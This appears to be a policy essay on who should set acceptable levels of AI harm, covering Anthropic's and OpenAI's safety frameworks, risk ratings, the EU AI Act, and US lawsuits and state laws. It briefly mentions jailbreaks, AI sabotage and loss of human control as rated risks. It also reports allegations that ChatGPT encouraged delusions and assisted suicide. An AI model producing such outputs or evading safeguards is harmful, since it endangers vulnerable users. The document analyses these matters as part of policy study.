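The assumption about sustained help is the weakest part of the case. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without AI, and it provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis. The classifiers in the public challenge were also larger than the ones it deployed. The evidence supports the claim that most novices would struggle, but it doesn't show how many dangerous answers get past the classifiers.

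### Ratings in words

Anthropic's earlier safety commitments were stronger than its current ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

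Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, explains that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't unilaterally commit to the recommendations.

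The policy requires a risk report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rivals' models already pose.

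Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, gave these ratings in February:

| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that advances too fast | Very low |

Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". In August, it revised the February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because its filters had not been running on contractors' conversations.

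The August report did quantify some of the dangers, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its estimates for novel weapons. Anthropic put the chance that any one capable group would try to make such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5–20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. For ten such groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 50, which matches the range of estimates Anthropic cites.

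The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and "low" could describe either. Even a small probability can mean large expected harm. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. One chance in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, so for such a weapon the expected damage would be about twice that of the COVID-19 example. Claude's contribution might be a small part of this, but a reader can't tell how small from the word "low".

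### OpenAI's standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates models by what they could help people do in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model rated High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model in development reaches the higher Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use, and senior management makes the final decision.

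The framework dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and still judged it by the existing framework.

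"Sufficiently minimized" is no more precise than "low". The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This argument from marginal risk lets the least careful competitor influence OpenAI's standard.

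Both frameworks are about severe or catastrophic harm. They don't set an acceptable level for fake nudes or dangerous answers to suicidal teenagers, although these harms are already happening.

### What evidence could prove a rating wrong?

The absence of an attack is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one expert thinks an AI-assisted attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100. The first would put the chance of ten years without an attack at 99.9%, and the second at about 90%. If ten years did pass without one, neither would have much reason to change their mind.

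Better evidence has to come from more frequent events. Anthropic's forecast about public jailbreaks is useful because it could prove wrong. In February, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, which is better than it had forecast. But it had taken longer than hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately. It had also put less emphasis on checking stored conversations for jailbreaks, one of the methods it had listed in 2025, because the results weren't actionable enough. Finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence that none exist when a company searches less thoroughly.

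Anthropic had also planned to watch for filters that worked on some products but not others. It regularly sent identical test prompts through its own platform and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. But these tests could reveal failures only on the routes Anthropic had thought to include, and they didn't reveal the gap on the contractors' platforms.

Outside reviewers can find errors that the company missed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on automated research and found problems with a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, including a small sample and a missing answer counted as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It considered the evidence in the report inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from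 automated R&D" section*, which took Anthropic's expected corrections into account, reached the same conclusion. A rating can therefore be right even if the argument for it is poor, but a reader who has only that argument has little reason to trust the rating.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April to request a review. The Next Web reports that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

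A company can also change the test. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, its models may now give those attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording fits the danger better, and it may be right. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons, especially when the change affects a pending decision.

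Someone also has to decide what the rules mean. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic broke its own policy by giving a powerful model to dozens of organisations without publishing a required assessment. The dispute is about what counts as a public release. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an Anthropic employee, makes such judgement calls.

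### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in requiring someone to judge whether remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, grade students or assess people's credit. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control what it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. The risk that remains, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

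The article doesn't define "acceptable", but it requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance, which makes it harder to choose a standard after seeing the results. But for most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance before putting the system on the market. Authorities can demand the documents later and impose fines.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Even then, Article 9 will not cover most of what a general chatbot does. For example, a company that sells a chatbot for marking exams will have to judge the remaining risk, but the article may not require this of a company whose chatbot discusses suicide with teenagers.

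The most capable general-purpose models come under other parts of the act, which require their providers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

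For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why. It must include a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It can go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it.

The code therefore requires companies to set a level in advance but lets each of them choose it. Unlike a purely voluntary policy, it also requires them to report their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. The 2026 postponement didn't cover these duties, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. If it uses that power to reject a company's criteria as too lax, regulators will begin to help set the level.

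GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the EU act and for laws in California and New York. California's law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide how much risk is too much.

### Product liability and the suits against OpenAI

In the United States, courts can judge a filter after it has failed to prevent an injury. Product liability law differs between states, but many use a test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under this test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and not using that design made the product "not reasonably safe".

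Suppose the parents of a 15-year-old sue over a dangerous answer about self-harm. They might argue that the company should have used a lower threshold for teenagers' accounts and offered a helpline when the filter flagged an answer. They would have to show that these measures were feasible and would probably have prevented the injury. The company could reply that the stricter filter would have kept other teenagers from getting help. Courts usually weigh the risks the alternative would have avoided against its costs and any loss of usefulness.

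Weighing the cost of a precaution equally against the harm it prevents is less strict than Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, which can require a precaution even when the cost is greater than the harm.

Courts have not yet established how far this law applies to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the company Character.AI go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its answers. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

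Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

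The accusation that OpenAI misled people is different from a claim about defective design. A company could have the best filter available and still mislead parents by calling its product safe. If the courts examine the design, OpenAI's reply will only partly answer the allegations, because a filter can be better than every competitor's and still lack an improvement that would be cheap to add. But a harmful answer doesn't by itself prove a defect, since even a well-designed filter will miss some.

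Lawsuits let injured people force a company to explain a decision, and a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. But a jury sees one grieving family and one alternative design, not the thousands of teenagers that design might have turned away. Many victims never sue, perhaps because they can't tell which company's model produced the fake image of them.

### Laws about what a chatbot may produce

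California regulates some chatbot outputs directly. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers systems that can meet a user's social needs. Operators may not let such a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

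The law requires a protocol but sets no maximum number of misses. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could rise because the filter improved, more users were in distress, or the filter flagged more harmless conversations. It doesn't measure how many dangerous answers got through.

Britain's Online Safety Act is broader and requires services to deal with illegal content and protect children. Parliament designed it in 2023 mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so a chatbot that only talked privately with one person could fall outside it. In February 2026, the government announced it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

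### Should companies set the level?

The best practical argument for letting companies set the level is that they can see what people ask, how often their filters fail and what a stricter setting would block. A legislator who demanded a 99.9% catch rate might not realise that it would also block thousands of people asking about their medicines. But knowing a filter's likely effects doesn't give a company the right to decide how many sexual fakes of strangers to accept in return for an image generator. Regulators can also demand this data, as Ofcom has done with social media companies.

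Companies can also act faster than regulators. Anthropic could build and evaluate a new classifier in an afternoon, and X restricted Grok's images long before regulators reached any decision. But setting the acceptable level of harm is a separate job from running the filter. An authority could leave a limit unchanged for years while the company adjusted its filter every day to stay below it. Aviation authorities similarly set safety targets without designing aircraft.

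Products also differ, so a service for crime novelists and a tutor for ten-year-olds shouldn't have the same limit on violence. Companies should have wide discretion over crude jokes and gory stories, because users can choose another product and hardly anyone else is affected. But the differences between products only justify different limits, which a public authority can also set.

The first argument for letting the public decide is that companies have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from a release and bear only part of the harm. Anthropic found that its own work passes a cost-benefit test, and Mowshowitz remarks that the company obviously can't be objective about this. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether commercial pressure has weakened a company's safety work. For example, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report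 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained.

Companies have reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, their reputations and staff who care about safety. Anthropic published its rating correction and several embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. But a company can't be relied on to find every failure itself. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar notes that Anthropic began checking its records for cybersecurity test incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

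A second argument is that people outside the conversation bear some of the harm. A woman whose classmate makes a fake nude of her has no contract with the AI company and no vote on its board, but she can vote for the lawmakers who regulate it. Whoever decides that she must live with a risk for other people's benefit should be someone she can help vote out of office. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people is a decision of this kind.

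Public authority also has limits. A French lawmaker doesn't answer to a Kenyan who uses the same chatbot, and a majority can vote for rules that expose a minority to most of the harm. Governments may also use a safety rule to suppress criticism, for example by classing jokes about a president as extremism. This risk is a good reason to confine binding limits to narrowly defined harms, such as sexual fakes of real people and help with weapons, and to let courts review those limits, but a much weaker reason to let companies set the limits on those harms.

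Anthropic's own policy supports part of this case, saying that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. A shared rule would also remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise, because a careful company would no longer lose ground to careless ones.

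### What outsiders would need to check a level

Suppose a company states that fewer than 2 in a million requests from teenagers end with a dangerous answer about self-harm. Outsiders could test this claim, unlike a claim that the rate is "low", but they would need much more information than the number.

They would first need the company's definition of a dangerous answer, with examples of borderline cases, and details of how it sampled and judged the answers. If the company examined 5 million random answers and found five dangerous ones, it would estimate a rate of 1 per million. With sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 per million, so the company couldn't yet be confident of meeting its limit.

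They would also need to know how much traffic the sample left out. If 3% of the requests bypassed the filter and 40 per million of those ended with a dangerous answer, the overall rate would be

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 40 = 2.17 per million

The service would then be over its limit even if the estimate for filtered traffic were exactly right. Some bypasses are deliberate. Anthropic's February report disclosed that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the weapons filters, and that a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Publishing these figures lets readers judge how much of the service a test result covers.

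The company would also have to publish how often it wrongly blocks outputs. Otherwise, it could meet any limit by refusing to talk to teenagers about their feelings. Accounts of individual cases can't replace these rates. Anthropic (2026), for example, says the cases in its September threat report are the most notable it found and aren't typical misuse.

Some of the evidence, such as teenagers' conversations and working ways around a weapons filter, has to stay private. An independent auditor could examine this material and publish a verdict, as METR did after seeing non-public evidence. Anthropic's policy sensibly requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and lets them publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But the company chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and in most cases decides whether to have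 a review at all. A regulator could make both decisions instead.

Finally, the company would have to say in advance who can order it to act if the rate exceeds the limit, and what it will do, such as tightening the filter within a week or suspending the feature. If it raised the limit instead, it would have to publish the old and new limits and the result that prompted the change.
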